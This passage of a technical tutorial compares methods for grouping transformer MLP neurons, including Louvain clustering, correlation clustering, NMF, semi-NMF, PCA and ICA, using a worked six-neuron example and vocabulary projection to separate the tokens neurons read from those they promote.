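In the six-neuron example, suppose that each neuron is linked to every token for which it is active, and that the three commas count as one token. Each of the four tokens is then linked to three neurons and adds 1/2 to the weight between each pair of them. N1, N2 and N5 share three numbers, so each pair has a weight of 1.5. N3, N4 and N5 share only the comma, so each pair has a weight of 0.5. Louvain puts N5 with the number neurons, for a modularity of 0.11, compared with 0 if N5 is with the comma neurons. If the three commas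 count as separate tokens, all these pairs have a weight of 1.5 and N5 is again tied between the two clusters. N6 has no links and stays out of both clusters, but N5 can still belong to only one.

Helm-Burger clustered each layer's neurons separately and said the most obvious improvement would be to use more contexts. Blondel and colleagues point out that Louvain's result depends on the order in which it visits the nodes. Modularity can also favour merging small groups. In a ring of 30 tightly connected groups of five nodes, Louvain first found all 30 groups and then joined them in pairs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ten Louvain runs, each with a different random seed, on a graph of GPT-2's attention heads, the parallel units of its attention layers. Nine runs gave five clusters and one gave six.

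The clusters also depend on what the links represent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found that Louvain wrongly split up modules when the links were the network's own connections between layers. Modularity is calculated as if any two nodes could be linked, but those connections only join neighbouring layers. Links based on shared tokens avoid this problem.

Louvain also returns clusters when there is no real grouping. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) applied it to neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL that have an unusually large effect on predictions of rare tokens, using correlations between activations as the links. Louvain found slightly more than two clusters on average, with a modularity of 0.07 to 0.11. Random sets of neurons of the same size gave about as many clusters and a modularity of 0.09, so Liu concluded that the rare-token neurons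 did not form distinct groups.

Shilov and colleagues used a similar graph on a much larger scale. For each prompt, they selected the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the model's top prediction. They measured influence by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in that activation. They then linked neurons that were often selected together.

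A simple count of shared prompts would favour neurons that are influential nearly everywhere. Two neurons that each appear in 10% of a million prompts would share about 10,000 by chance. If each appears in 0.1%, they would be expected to share only one, so 50 would be remarkable. Shilov and colleagues therefore weighted each link by how far the count exceeded the number expected by chance. They divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, and had to choose a resolution, which controls the size of the groups. In tests that switched neurons off, groups from the best single resolution accounted for part of the prediction on 5.7% of new prompts. Combining six resolutions raised this to 10.3%. A graph method avoids the choice of k, but it has other settings that also affect the groups.

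Shilov and colleagues also tested whether activations alone were enough to select the neurons. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, selecting neurons by both activation and gradient produced groups that passed the tests on 9.9% of prompts. Selecting them by the size of the activation alone produced groups that passed on 2.7%, slightly less than the 2.9% for groups with shuffled members. This experiment did not test k-means, which compares whole rows, but it suggests that a strongly active neuron often has little influence on the next token.

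### Correlation clustering and redundant neurons

Dalvi and colleagues had earlier grouped neurons by correlation to find ones that a model could do without. They studied BERT and XLNet, and their neurons were the 768 numbers in each layer's output vector, not the hidden units of the MLP layers. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, then repeatedly merged the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. They stopped merging at a set threshold, so they did not have to choose k.

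To test the clusters, the researchers kept one random neuron from each and trained classifiers on the remaining activations for tasks such as identifying parts of speech. With a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy. A classifier could therefore recover the same information from far fewer neurons, but this does not show that the models would make the same predictions without the discarded ones. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers.

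The absolute value in 1 − |r| is useful for finding redundant neurons, because a classifier can reverse the sign of a neuron's activation, but it is a poor choice for finding types of token. In the six-neuron example, N1 and N3 have a correlation of −1, so their distance is 0 and the number neurons end up in the same cluster as the comma neurons. With 1 − r, the distance is 2 and the two groups stay separate.

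Correlation clustering and Helm-Burger's graph can also disagree about which neurons belong together. Two neurons with identical activations may have opposite write vectors, so one raises the logit of "7" and the other lowers it. Correlation clustering still groups them because it ignores their effect on the output. Causal tracing measures that effect, so an active neuron that doesn't influence the answer should receive no link.

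Correlation clustering also takes much more computation in larger models, because it needs a value for every pair of neurons. DistilGPT2 has about 170 million pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B, with 458,752 neurons, has about 105 billion.

### Clustering token positions instead of neurons

Clustering the same activation matrix by column groups token positions at which the neurons have similar activations, which helps show which steps the model processes alike. In the six-neuron example, the columns for "4", "5" and "6" are all (4, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0), and the three comma columns are all (0, 0, 3, 1, 2, 0), so two clusters give a sum of squares of zero. N5 doesn't affect the distances because its value is the same in every column. However, this method groups tokens, so it doesn't identify a group of neurons that an experimenter could switch off.

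*How are activations in a transformer clustered together* describes a way to compare activations in a small model trained to add four-digit numbers. The user picks one example and finds others with similar activations at the same stage of the calculation. Their shared features suggest what the model is doing at that stage, such as selecting a digit or accounting for a carry.

It is easy to cluster token positions instead of neurons by mistake. Ecco swaps the rows and columns of the activation matrix before it applies NMF, so each row represents a token position. The k-means function in scikit-learn, a Python library, groups the rows of its input, so the user would have to swap the matrix back before running k-means to get clusters of neurons.

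## Factorising activations into overlapping groups

Clustering token positions indirectly identifies groups of neurons, because each cluster's centre has one entry per neuron. In the six-neuron example, the centres (4, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0) for numbers and (0, 0, 3, 1, 2, 0) for commas can be read as weighted lists of neurons, with N5 in both. NMF, which Alammar used to find the factors in DistilGPT2, also produces groups that can overlap, but it allows several groups to be active at the same token.

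### Weights and strengths

As a formula, NMF's approximation of the activation matrix A is

A ≈ WH, with no negative entries in A, W or H.

Each column of W holds the neurons' weights in one factor, and each row of H holds one factor's strength at each position in the text. Multiplying a neuron's weight in each factor by that factor's strength at a position, then adding the results, approximates the neuron's activation there.

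The six-neuron example has an exact solution with two factors. The number factor has a strength of 1 at each number and 0 at each comma, and the comma factor has the opposite pattern. The weights are:

| Neuron | Number factor | Comma factor |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 4 | 0 |
| N2 | 2 | 0 |
| N3 | 0 | 3 |
| N4 | 0 | 1 |
| N5 | 2 | 2 |
| N6 | 0 | 0 |

At a number, N5's activation is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2, and at a comma it is 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The product reproduces all 36 activations, whereas the best k-means result with two clusters had a sum of squares of 30. K-means is the same factorisation with every row of W restricted to a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, even the rows for N5 and the silent N6.

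A token's activations can also combine both factors. Suppose the text contained "1,000" and the six activations at its comma were (2, 1, 3, 1, 3, 0). These equal half the number factor plus the whole comma factor, so the comma's column in H is (0.5, 1). K-means on token positions would have to put this comma with the numbers, with the other commas or in a cluster of its own.

The factors behave like parts because negative entries are not allowed. If a factor contains N3 and is active at a number, it adds to N3's activation there, and no other factor can subtract that contribution. Since N3 is inactive at numbers, the approximation is better if the number factor leaves N3 out. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), contrast this with principal component analysis, whose components can cancel one another.

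### Finding the two matrices

The usual aim is to minimise the squared error,

E = Σ (Aᵢₜ − (WH)ᵢₜ)²,

where the sum runs over every neuron i and every position t. Lee and Seung start with positive values in W and H and alternate between two updates:

W ← W × (AHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

H ← H × (WᵀA) / (WᵀWH)

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The products inside the brackets are ordinary matrix products, but the multiplication and division outside them apply to each entry separately. For a weight in W, the numerator measures how well the neuron's real activations match the factor's strengths, and the denominator measures the same for the current approximation. If the approximation is too low where the factor is strong, the ratio is above 1 and the weight grows.

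Suppose every weight in the six-neuron example starts at 1. The number factor starts with a strength of 2 at numbers and 1 at commas, and the comma factor with 1 at numbers and 2 at commas. The product is then 3 everywhere, and the squared error is 186. One update of W gives these weights:

| Neuron | Number factor | Comma factor |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| N2 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| N3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
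| N4 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| N5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| N6 | 0 | 0 |

The error falls to 35.6. Updating H then raises the number factor's strength at numbers from 2 to 2.69 and lowers it at commas from 1 to 0.62, which reduces the error to 29.0. Further rounds continue to separate the factors.

The updates are a form of gradient descent, which changes each value in the direction that reduces the error. An ordinary step would add η(WᵀA − WᵀWH) to H, where η is the step size, and could make an entry negative. Lee and Seung give each entry its own step size, H/(WᵀWH). The update then simplifies to multiplying each entry by a ratio that cannot be negative. They proved that neither update can increase the error. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a supplementary guide to the proofs.

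The guarantee doesn't extend to finding the best solution. The error has no false minima when only W or only H changes, but it can have them when both change. Different starting values can therefore lead to different factors, as with k-means.

Because the algorithm updates entries by multiplying them, an entry that starts at zero stays there. A starting matrix with many zeros therefore rules out some solutions in advance. N3's weight in the number factor can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, so a researcher who counts every neuron with a weight above zero will include N3 in that factor however long the algorithm runs.

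### How many neurons belong to a factor

Counting a factor's members requires a cutoff. If 100 neurons in a factor have a weight of 1 and 5,000 have a weight of 0.01, counting all weights above zero gives 5,100 members, but the weaker 5,000 contribute only 0.5% of the sum of squared weights. A cutoff of 0.1 would leave only the 100 stronger neurons.

Alammar gave no cutoff for deciding which neurons belong to each DistilGPT2 factor, and the code in Ecco's documentation contains no rule for counting them. The code runs scikit-learn's NMF for up to 500 iterations and leaves the neuron weights in the fitted model, where a user can retrieve them. Scikit-learn's default algorithm, unlike the multiplicative updates, can set a weight to exactly zero, so Alammar may have counted every neuron with a nonzero weight.

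A cutoff also depends on the scale of the factor. Doubling all weights in the number factor and halving its strengths leaves the product unchanged, but it raises N5's weight in that factor to 4 while its weight in the comma factor stays at 2. To make weights comparable, the researcher can rescale each factor so that its greatest strength is 1. A weight then equals the activation that the factor contributes to the neuron at the factor's strongest token.

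Even with a fixed scale, the overlap between factors may not be unique. Consider two neurons, one with an activation of 3 at numbers and 1 at commas, and the other with 1 at numbers and 3 at commas. NMF can describe them exactly in two ways:

| Solution | Weights of the neurons | Strengths at numbers | Strengths at commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
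| Separate neurons | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Both neurons belong to both factors in the top row, but each belongs to only one in the bottom row. The error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. The six-neuron example has only one exact solution, apart from changes of order and scale, because N1 and N2 are inactive at commas and N3 and N4 are inactive at numbers. In a real model, many neurons are somewhat active at both kinds of token, so the overlap of 4,365 neurons between Alammar's number and comma factors could depend partly on which solution the algorithm reached.

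### Choosing the number of factors and the layers

As with the number of clusters in k-means, a small error alone doesn't mean the number of factors is right. For the six neurons, the lowest error is 114 with no factors, 37.8 with one and zero with two, which makes two the obvious choice. Real activations contain more variation, and the error usually keeps falling gradually as factors are added.

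If there are as many factors as token positions, each position can have its own factor, with a strength of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The approximation is then exact but useless. Having many factors also makes it easier to give each repeated word its own factor, which helps explain why Alammar found factors for single words such as "nothing" after raising the number far enough.

To check the factors, a researcher can find them in one set of texts, keep the neuron weights fixed and calculate the strengths that best fit a second set. If ten extra factors reduce the error in the first set but hardly change it in the second, they probably describe peculiarities of the first. The researcher also needs to look at the tokens, because three factors for the start, middle and end of a list may be a nuisance in a search for number neurons but useful in a study of how the model keeps count.

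Using more factors is possible only with enough text. Shafran and colleagues tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 factors on 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts. They scored each factor by how much more closely activations matched it in new sentences about its concept than in neutral sentences. Scores generally improved with more factors, but fell in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that this layer may have represented fewer meaningful concepts than the factors they asked for.

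Factorising all layers together can reveal neurons in different layers that are active at the same tokens. However, a layer with larger activations can dominate the squared error unless the researcher divides each neuron's row by its norm. Z-scoring doesn't work with ordinary NMF, because subtracting the mean produces negative values.

Factorising one layer at a time makes it easier to interpret what a factor adds to the residual stream. Ecco can factorise layers separately or together, but the code on its documentation page has a bug. If the user gives a first layer but no last layer, the code uses the number of texts as the upper limit instead of the number of layers. With a single text, requesting layers from 0 upwards returns only layer 0, and requesting layers from 3 upwards produces an error. Giving both limits avoids this. The upper limit is not included, so limits of 0 and 1 select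 layer 0.

### Semi-NMF for negative activations

Replacing negative values with zero, as Ecco does, changes each GELU activation by at most 0.17, but the change can be much larger in gated models. If a neuron has an activation of 3 at numbers and −3 at commas, ordinary NMF with this replacement would treat the neuron as inactive at commas, although it adds −3 times its write vector there.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, developed a version that accepts both signs. They wrote the result of k-means as the product of a matrix of cluster centres and a matrix of ones and zeros that assigns each data point to a centre. They then allowed the ones and zeros to become any non-negative numbers. In the notation of Shafran and colleagues, who applied this method to MLP neurons, the factorisation is

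A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y.

Z contains the neurons' weights and Y contains the factors' strengths at each token, like W and H in NMF. The gated neuron can now have a weight of 3 in the number factor and −3 in the comma factor. Since each column of A is a token position, the method is a looser form of clustering token positions, and the groups of neurons come from the cluster centres.

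The algorithm again alternates between the matrices. Because Z can have either sign, its update is an ordinary least-squares solution:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable when two factors have nearly the same strengths. The update for Y has to avoid negative values:

Y ← Y × √[([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y)]

The subscript + keeps the positive entries of a matrix and replaces the rest with zero. The subscript − does the same for the negative entries and removes their minus signs. Everything under the root is therefore non-negative, and so is the new Y. The terms in the numerator increase a strength, and those in the denominator decrease it.

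Allowing negative weights also creates more solutions. The six-neuron example has one exact solution under NMF but many under semi-NMF. For example, the number factor can keep its weights of (4, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0) and have a strength of 1 at numbers and 0.5 at commas. If the comma factor has weights of (−2, −1, 3, 1, 1, 0) and is active only at commas, its negative weights cancel the activity that the number factor adds to N1 and N2 there. The product still matches the activations exactly, but the factors no longer look like a number group and a comma group.

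The constraint on Y generally reduces accuracy only slightly. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* (2014) proves that semi-NMF with r factors fits at least as well as the best unconstrained approximation with r − 1, because one extra factor, equal to minus the sum of the others, is enough to replace all the negative strengths. In a small example by Ding and colleagues, semi-NMF with two factors left an error of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the best unconstrained approximation. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the factors are meaningful.

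To narrow the choice, Shafran and colleagues at every step keep only the top p% of weights in each factor by absolute value and set the rest to zero. In the six-neuron example, keeping three weights per factor leaves the clean solution unchanged but damages the one with negative weights. Ding and colleagues' proof that the updates never increase the error does not cover this step, since deleting weights can make the fit worse.

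With p = 1%, a factor in Llama-3.1-8B can include at most 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. GPT-2 Small has narrower layers, so the researchers used 5%, or about 154 of 3,072. The rule caps every factor at nearly the same size, even though some token categories may depend on a few neurons and others on several hundred.

Shafran and colleagues also tried 5% and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Their results only partly support their claim that 1% is the best setting. In the test of how well factors detected their concepts, 10% had the highest average in four of the six layers, though the differences were small compared with the spread between factors. A second test amplified each factor and scored the resulting text for fluency and for the factor's concept. In that test, 1% had the highest average in all five layers.

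The starting values affected speed more than these scores. Random starts took an average of 3,325 rounds to converge, compared with 2,474 for starts based on singular value decomposition (SVD, a standard way to find the best unconstrained approximation) and 1,484 for starts based on k-means. For k-means starts, Ding and colleagues add 0.2 to every entry of the assignment matrix, because entries that start at zero would otherwise stay there. The three kinds of start may have led to different groups of neurons even though their average scores were similar.

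Ding and colleagues also proposed convex-NMF, in which each factor must be a weighted average of real columns of A. A researcher could then trace a factor's neuron weights back to particular tokens. In their small example, the error rose to 0.309, but the factors were much closer to the k-means centres than semi-NMF's factors were.

### From neuron weights to a direction in the residual stream

Each neuron has a fixed write vector, so a group of neurons in one layer has one too. Shafran and colleagues calculate it by multiplying each neuron's write vector by its weight in the factor and adding up the results:

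f = Σ zⱼvⱼ

Here zⱼ is the weight of neuron j and vⱼ is its write vector. Multiplying f by the factor's strength at a token gives the factor's contribution to the residual stream there. Together, the factors approximate the layer's output, apart from its fixed bias, as a sum over perhaps 100 groups instead of thousands of neurons.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and that the first raises the logit of "7" and the second raises the logit of the comma. N1 has the write vector (1, 0), N2 has (1, −1) and N5 has (0, 1). The number factor's direction is

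4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, −1) + 2 × (0, 1) = (6, 0).

N2 lowers the comma's logit and N5 raises it by the same amount, so together the three neurons promote only "7". Looking at them separately would suggest that two of them affect the comma.

Researchers can compare this direction with the vocabulary's vectors, as they do for single neurons, but this comparison leaves out the effect of later layers. The factorisation minimises errors in the activations, not in the layer's output. A small error in a neuron with a long write vector can therefore change that output more than a larger error in a neuron with a short one.

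### Merging groups for single weekdays

Instead of choosing one number of factors, Shafran and colleagues factorised the factors themselves. The first round approximates A by Z₀Y₀. The next approximates the weights Z₀ by Z₁Y₁, where Z₁ has fewer columns, which gives

A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀.

Further rounds do the same with Z₁ and its successors. The researchers used 400, 200, 100 and 50 factors, then adjusted all the matrices together by gradient descent to reduce the error in A.

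A simplified example shows why related groups merge. Suppose the Monday group has weights of (3, 3, 1, 0) and the Tuesday group (3, 3, 0, 1). A single group with weights of (3, 3, 0.5, 0.5) can replace both with a squared error of 1, compared with a sum of squared weights of 38 across the two groups. If two groups of the same strength had no neurons in common, the best single replacement would have an error of 19. When the algorithm has fewer factors, it therefore adds the least error by merging groups that share their strongest neurons.

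For the real experiment, the researchers had a language model write 200 sentences about days, months, years and other units of time, and recorded GPT-2 Small's activations. The early factors included groups for single weekdays. In later rounds, these merged into broader groups, such as one for the middle of the week and one for "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and finally into one for days of the week in general. The researchers named each group after the text where it was most active and drew links only where a weight exceeded a threshold.

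The neuron weights support this interpretation. The groups for the seven days of the week all shared a core of strong neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. The Saturday and Sunday groups shared more neurons with each other than with the groups for Monday to Friday. Randomly chosen groups shared few neurons with any of the seven.

Shafran and colleagues tested the same idea on 873 sentences about everyday things and their parts. They factorised the activations in two rounds, with 500 and then 200 factors, and amplified each broad or narrow group separately to see which tokens it promoted. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of the tokens most strongly promoted by the narrow groups were also among the top 50 for their broad group, compared with 5% when groups were matched at random. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. The hierarchy therefore partly reflects which tokens the groups promote.

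### Principal and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) has a longer history in the study of neural networks. Elman used it in 1991 to follow the internal states of a recurrent network from word to word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models. PCA starts by subtracting each neuron's average activation. The first component is the weighted combination of neurons that varies most across the text, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones.

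In the six-neuron example, a single component with weights (2, 1, −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0) captures all the variation. Its strength is 1 at numbers and −1 at commas. The component summarises the data efficiently, but it describes a contrast between two groups instead of the groups themselves. N5 has a weight of zero, like the silent N6, because N5's activation never differs from its average.

The signs are also easy to misread. N3's negative weight means only that N3 and N1 change in opposite directions. It does not mean that N3 suppresses numbers, since reversing the signs of both the weights and the strengths leaves the component unchanged. PCA is more useful for estimating how many separate patterns a text produces than for listing the neurons behind each one.

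Independent component analysis (ICA) also allows both signs, but looks for components whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. Ideally, knowing one component's strength at a token would not help predict another's. Sums of independent quantities tend to be closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves, so ICA separates the components by searching for combinations of neurons whose values are furthest from normal. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies a related idea to a single neuron's weights, looking for unusual patterns across the vocabulary's logits instead of across recorded activations.

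Token categories are never completely independent, since a token cannot be both a number and a comma. In a text that alternates between the two, their correlation is −1. If each category makes up only 1% of a long text, the correlation is about −0.01, so they are nearly independent. ICA therefore works better on long, varied texts than on Alammar's counting sequence. The 2021 paper on Ecco lists PCA and ICA as alternatives to NMF, although the library's NMF tool does not include them.

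### Matching the method to the activations

The signs of the activations are a good starting point for choosing a method:

| Method | Neuron weights | Strengths at tokens | Suitable activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | ReLU, or GELU with negative values set to zero |
| Semi-NMF | either sign | non-negative | gated neurons, or GELU with its negative values |
| PCA | either sign | either sign | any, mainly to estimate the number of patterns |
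| ICA | either sign | either sign | any, in long texts where each pattern is rare |

For GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, ordinary NMF is usually enough to find groups and label their tokens. It is less reliable for calculating the groups' total effect, because many small negative values can add up. If 2,500 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and their write vectors have the same length and point in unrelated directions, their combined output is about as large as that of one neuron with an activation of 5.

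Ordinary NMF can also work for gated models if the researcher gives each neuron two rows, one for its positive activations and one for the size of its negative activations. This follows Shabalin and Piotrowski, who treat the two signs as separate units. A neuron that is positive at numbers and negative at commas can then have its positive half in the number factor and its negative half in the comma factor. When calculating a factor's direction in the residual stream, the researcher has to reverse the sign of the write vector for the negative half.

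## Telling the token a group reads from the token it produces

All these methods group neurons by their activations alone, so a group may respond to the token just read, help produce the next one, or do both. These roles are especially hard to distinguish in Alammar's counting text because commas and numbers alternate, so a group that detects commas is active at the same steps as a group that predicts numbers.

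A neuron that seems to produce a token may instead be responding to an earlier one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron that is active when the token before the one just read contains a comma. In a counting text, such a neuron would be active while the model reads "5", just before the model writes a comma, so it would look like a comma producer.

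### Text in which commas and numbers come apart

One remedy is to record the group's activity in text where commas and numbers also occur separately. Such a text has four kinds of position:

- a comma followed by a number, as in "4, 5";
- a comma followed by something else, as in "apples, pears";
- another token followed by a number, as in "Chapter 7";
- another token followed by something else, as in "the old house".

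The researcher averages the group's activity over each kind. For a cluster this is the mean activation of its neurons, and for a factor it is the factor's strength. Here is an invented result for a group labelled "numbers":

| | Number next | Other token next |
|---|---|---|
| Comma just read | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Other token just read | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The group responds mainly to reading a comma, which raises its activity by 2.8, while a following number adds only 0.2. After a comma, it is nearly as active before a word as before a number, and without a comma it is almost inactive even before a number. The counting text can't show this because its positions all come either after a comma and before a number (top left) or after a number and before a comma (bottom right). The group's activity there would be 3.2 before numbers and 0.2 before commas, which explains why it was mislabeled.

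A group that predicts numbers would have high values in the left-hand column instead. If only the top-left value were high, the group would depend on the combination of the token it reads and the token it produces, as a group for lists of numbers might.

Keeping the four averages separate is important. Suppose that 90 of the 100 numbers in a text follow a comma, but only 10 of 100 other tokens do. The same group's average activity is then 2.92 before numbers and 0.48 before other tokens, and almost all of this difference comes from the commas.

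When a number takes up several tokens, such as "15" followed by "64", GPT-2 reads one part of the number and produces the next. These positions should have their own row, or a group that reads digits will seem to predict digits.

The researcher also has to decide whether "number next" means that the next token in the text is a number or that the model predicts one. The two can differ greatly. In a test on about 10 million tokens of varied text, the token " an" (with its leading space) occurred 12,000 times, but it was GPT-2 Large's top prediction only about 1,500 times. The model's predictions are the better choice for studying what it produces.

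Even a group that is active before numbers in every context may not promote them. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens, such as years, but are active far more often when one of those tokens comes next. They suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. The two-by-two table would wrongly classify such a neuron as a number producer.

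### What a group adds to the logits

The second remedy is to calculate which tokens the group promotes. At one position in the text, the group's addition to the logit of token t is

L(t) = Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · uₜ),

where the sum runs over the group's neurons. As before, aᵢ is a neuron's activation and vᵢ is its write vector. The output vector uₜ is the one that the model compares with the final residual stream to compute the logit of t. Comparing a vector inside the model with all the output vectors in this way is called vocabulary projection.

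For a factor, the neuron's weight times the factor's strength should replace aᵢ, so that a neuron in two factors counts towards each only in proportion to its share.

To score a whole category of tokens, such as numbers, the researcher averages L(t) over the category and subtracts the average over other tokens. The subtraction is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. In this invented example, the columns for tokens give vᵢ · uₜ, and the last row gives L(t):

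| Neuron | Activation | "6" | "7" | comma | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Group | | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The average is 1.5 for the two numbers and 1.2 for the other tokens, so the group favours numbers by 0.3. Neuron A contributes +0.9 to this difference and neuron C −0.6. Neuron B adds 0.8 to every logit and therefore has no effect. With nothing else changed, a difference of 0.3 multiplies the ratio of a typical number's probability to that of a typical other token by about 1.35, which is e to the power of 0.3. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean.)

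An average over number tokens can hide which ones a group promotes. A group that adds 10 to the logit of "7" and nothing to 99 other numbers has the same average as one that adds 0.1 to all 100. It is also more informative to compare numbers with plausible alternatives, such as a comma, "and" or a line break, than with the whole vocabulary, because most tokens are very unlikely at any given position.

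Token frequency can also distort the score. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them, in the last layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. If such a neuron lowered each logit by 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the token's frequency, the logit of a token 1,000 times rarer than another would rise by 0.69 relative to the other's. The neuron would then seem to promote years such as "1837" because they are years, when it promotes them because they are rare. Comparing years with other tokens of similar frequency avoids this mistake.

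### The " an" neuron

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large helps produce the token " an". In the texts that activate it most, the next token is " an". Its write vector has a much larger dot product with the output vector of " an" than with those of tokens such as " any" and " had".

Researchers tested the neuron with two prompts about picking fruit. When the prompt mentioned an apple tree, the model gave " an" a probability of 64%, and when it mentioned a lemon tree, " a" was more probable than " an". The researchers then ran the lemon prompt with the neuron's activation copied from the apple prompt, a technique called activation patching, and measured how far the logit of " an" exceeded that of " a". Patching the neuron recovered 50% of the difference between the two prompts, while patching its whole MLP layer recovered 49%. The layer's other neurons therefore added nothing overall in this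 example, and may have slightly raised the logit of " a" relative to " an".

This neuron acts one step earlier than the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". A search for neurons active around "an" could find both kinds and give them the same label.

The neuron's activity matches the model's predictions of " an" unusually well. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 of the same model promotes both " though" and " however". Its activity is a poor guide to whether the model will predict " though", because the model often predicts " however" instead. A neuron like this is better labelled with a category of tokens than with a single token.

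### Normalisation and later layers

The formula for L(t) leaves out part of a group's effect. Before computing the logits, GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the final residual stream, divides the result by its standard deviation s and multiplies each number by a trained weight. The weights are fixed, so the researcher can include them in the output vectors, but s varies by position and depends partly on the group itself. Dividing L(t) by the recorded s gives the group's direct effect, but switching the group off would also change s and therefore every logit.

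Stolfo and colleagues measured how much this matters in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average, first letting s change and then holding it fixed. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six "entropy neurons". In some cases, the effect with s fixed was only a small fraction of the effect when s could change.

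Entropy neurons write almost entirely in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. They make the residual stream longer, which increases s and brings all the logits closer together. For example, if one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, that token is 7.4 times as likely. Doubling s reduces the difference to 1 and the ratio to 2.7. The formula would give these neurons a score near zero for every category, even though one of them has a large effect on the model's confidence. In repeated text, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70% when Stolfo and colleagues stopped this neuron from rising above its average.

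For groups outside the last MLP layer, the formula also misses effects that pass through later layers. A group might score zero for number tokens and still activate later neurons that promote them, or it might score highly but have later layers cancel its contribution.

GPT-2 uses the same vectors for the tokens it reads and the tokens it predicts, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. In early layers, a high dot product between a neuron's write vector and the vector for "7" therefore doesn't show whether the neuron is making "7" more likely as the next token or strengthening the model's representation of a "7" it has just read.

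### Neurons that read and neurons that write

Several studies have used activations and vocabulary projection to sort individual neurons by role. Gurnee and colleagues trained five GPT-2 Medium models from different random starting weights, then used 100 million tokens to look for neurons in one model that had close counterparts in the others. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold, so the clear roles described below apply to a small minority.

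The most common type on the reading side was the unigram neuron, which is active when the token just read is a particular word or part of a word. Many had near duplicates, some of which responded differently depending on whether the same letters formed a whole word, began one or came in the middle. A search for groups that read "on" should therefore cover versions of the token with and without a leading space or a capital letter.

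On the writing side, the researchers found three patterns in the neurons' direct effects on the logits:

- Prediction neurons raise a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others almost unchanged.
- Suppression neurons lower such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- Partition neurons divide most of the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

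Two statistics help find the first two types automatically. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised values, and is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Skew is the average third power, and its sign shows which side the extreme values are on. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logits of 100 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and 0 to the others. Its kurtosis is about 500, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and its skew is about 22. A neuron that subtracts 1 from the same tokens has the same kurtosis and a skew of about −22. The same calculation works for a group, with L(t) in place of the single neuron's effect.

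A neuron can activate on one token and promote different ones. *Neurons in Large Language Models* identified 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model that each activate almost only on one to five particular tokens. More than 80% of these neurons lower the logits of the tokens that activate them. For instance, a neuron that detects "weather" lowers the logit of "weather" and raises those of "patterns" and "conditions".

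A complete description therefore has to cover both what activates a group and which tokens it promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active in text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". They compared automatic descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron or feature with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. Descriptions based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what would activate the neuron or feature, while those based on promoted tokens were better at predicting its effect on the model's text. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed the test of predicting activation in 86% of cases, compared with 71% for descriptions based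 on the promoted tokens found by vocabulary projection. Combining the two kinds of description gave the best results overall.

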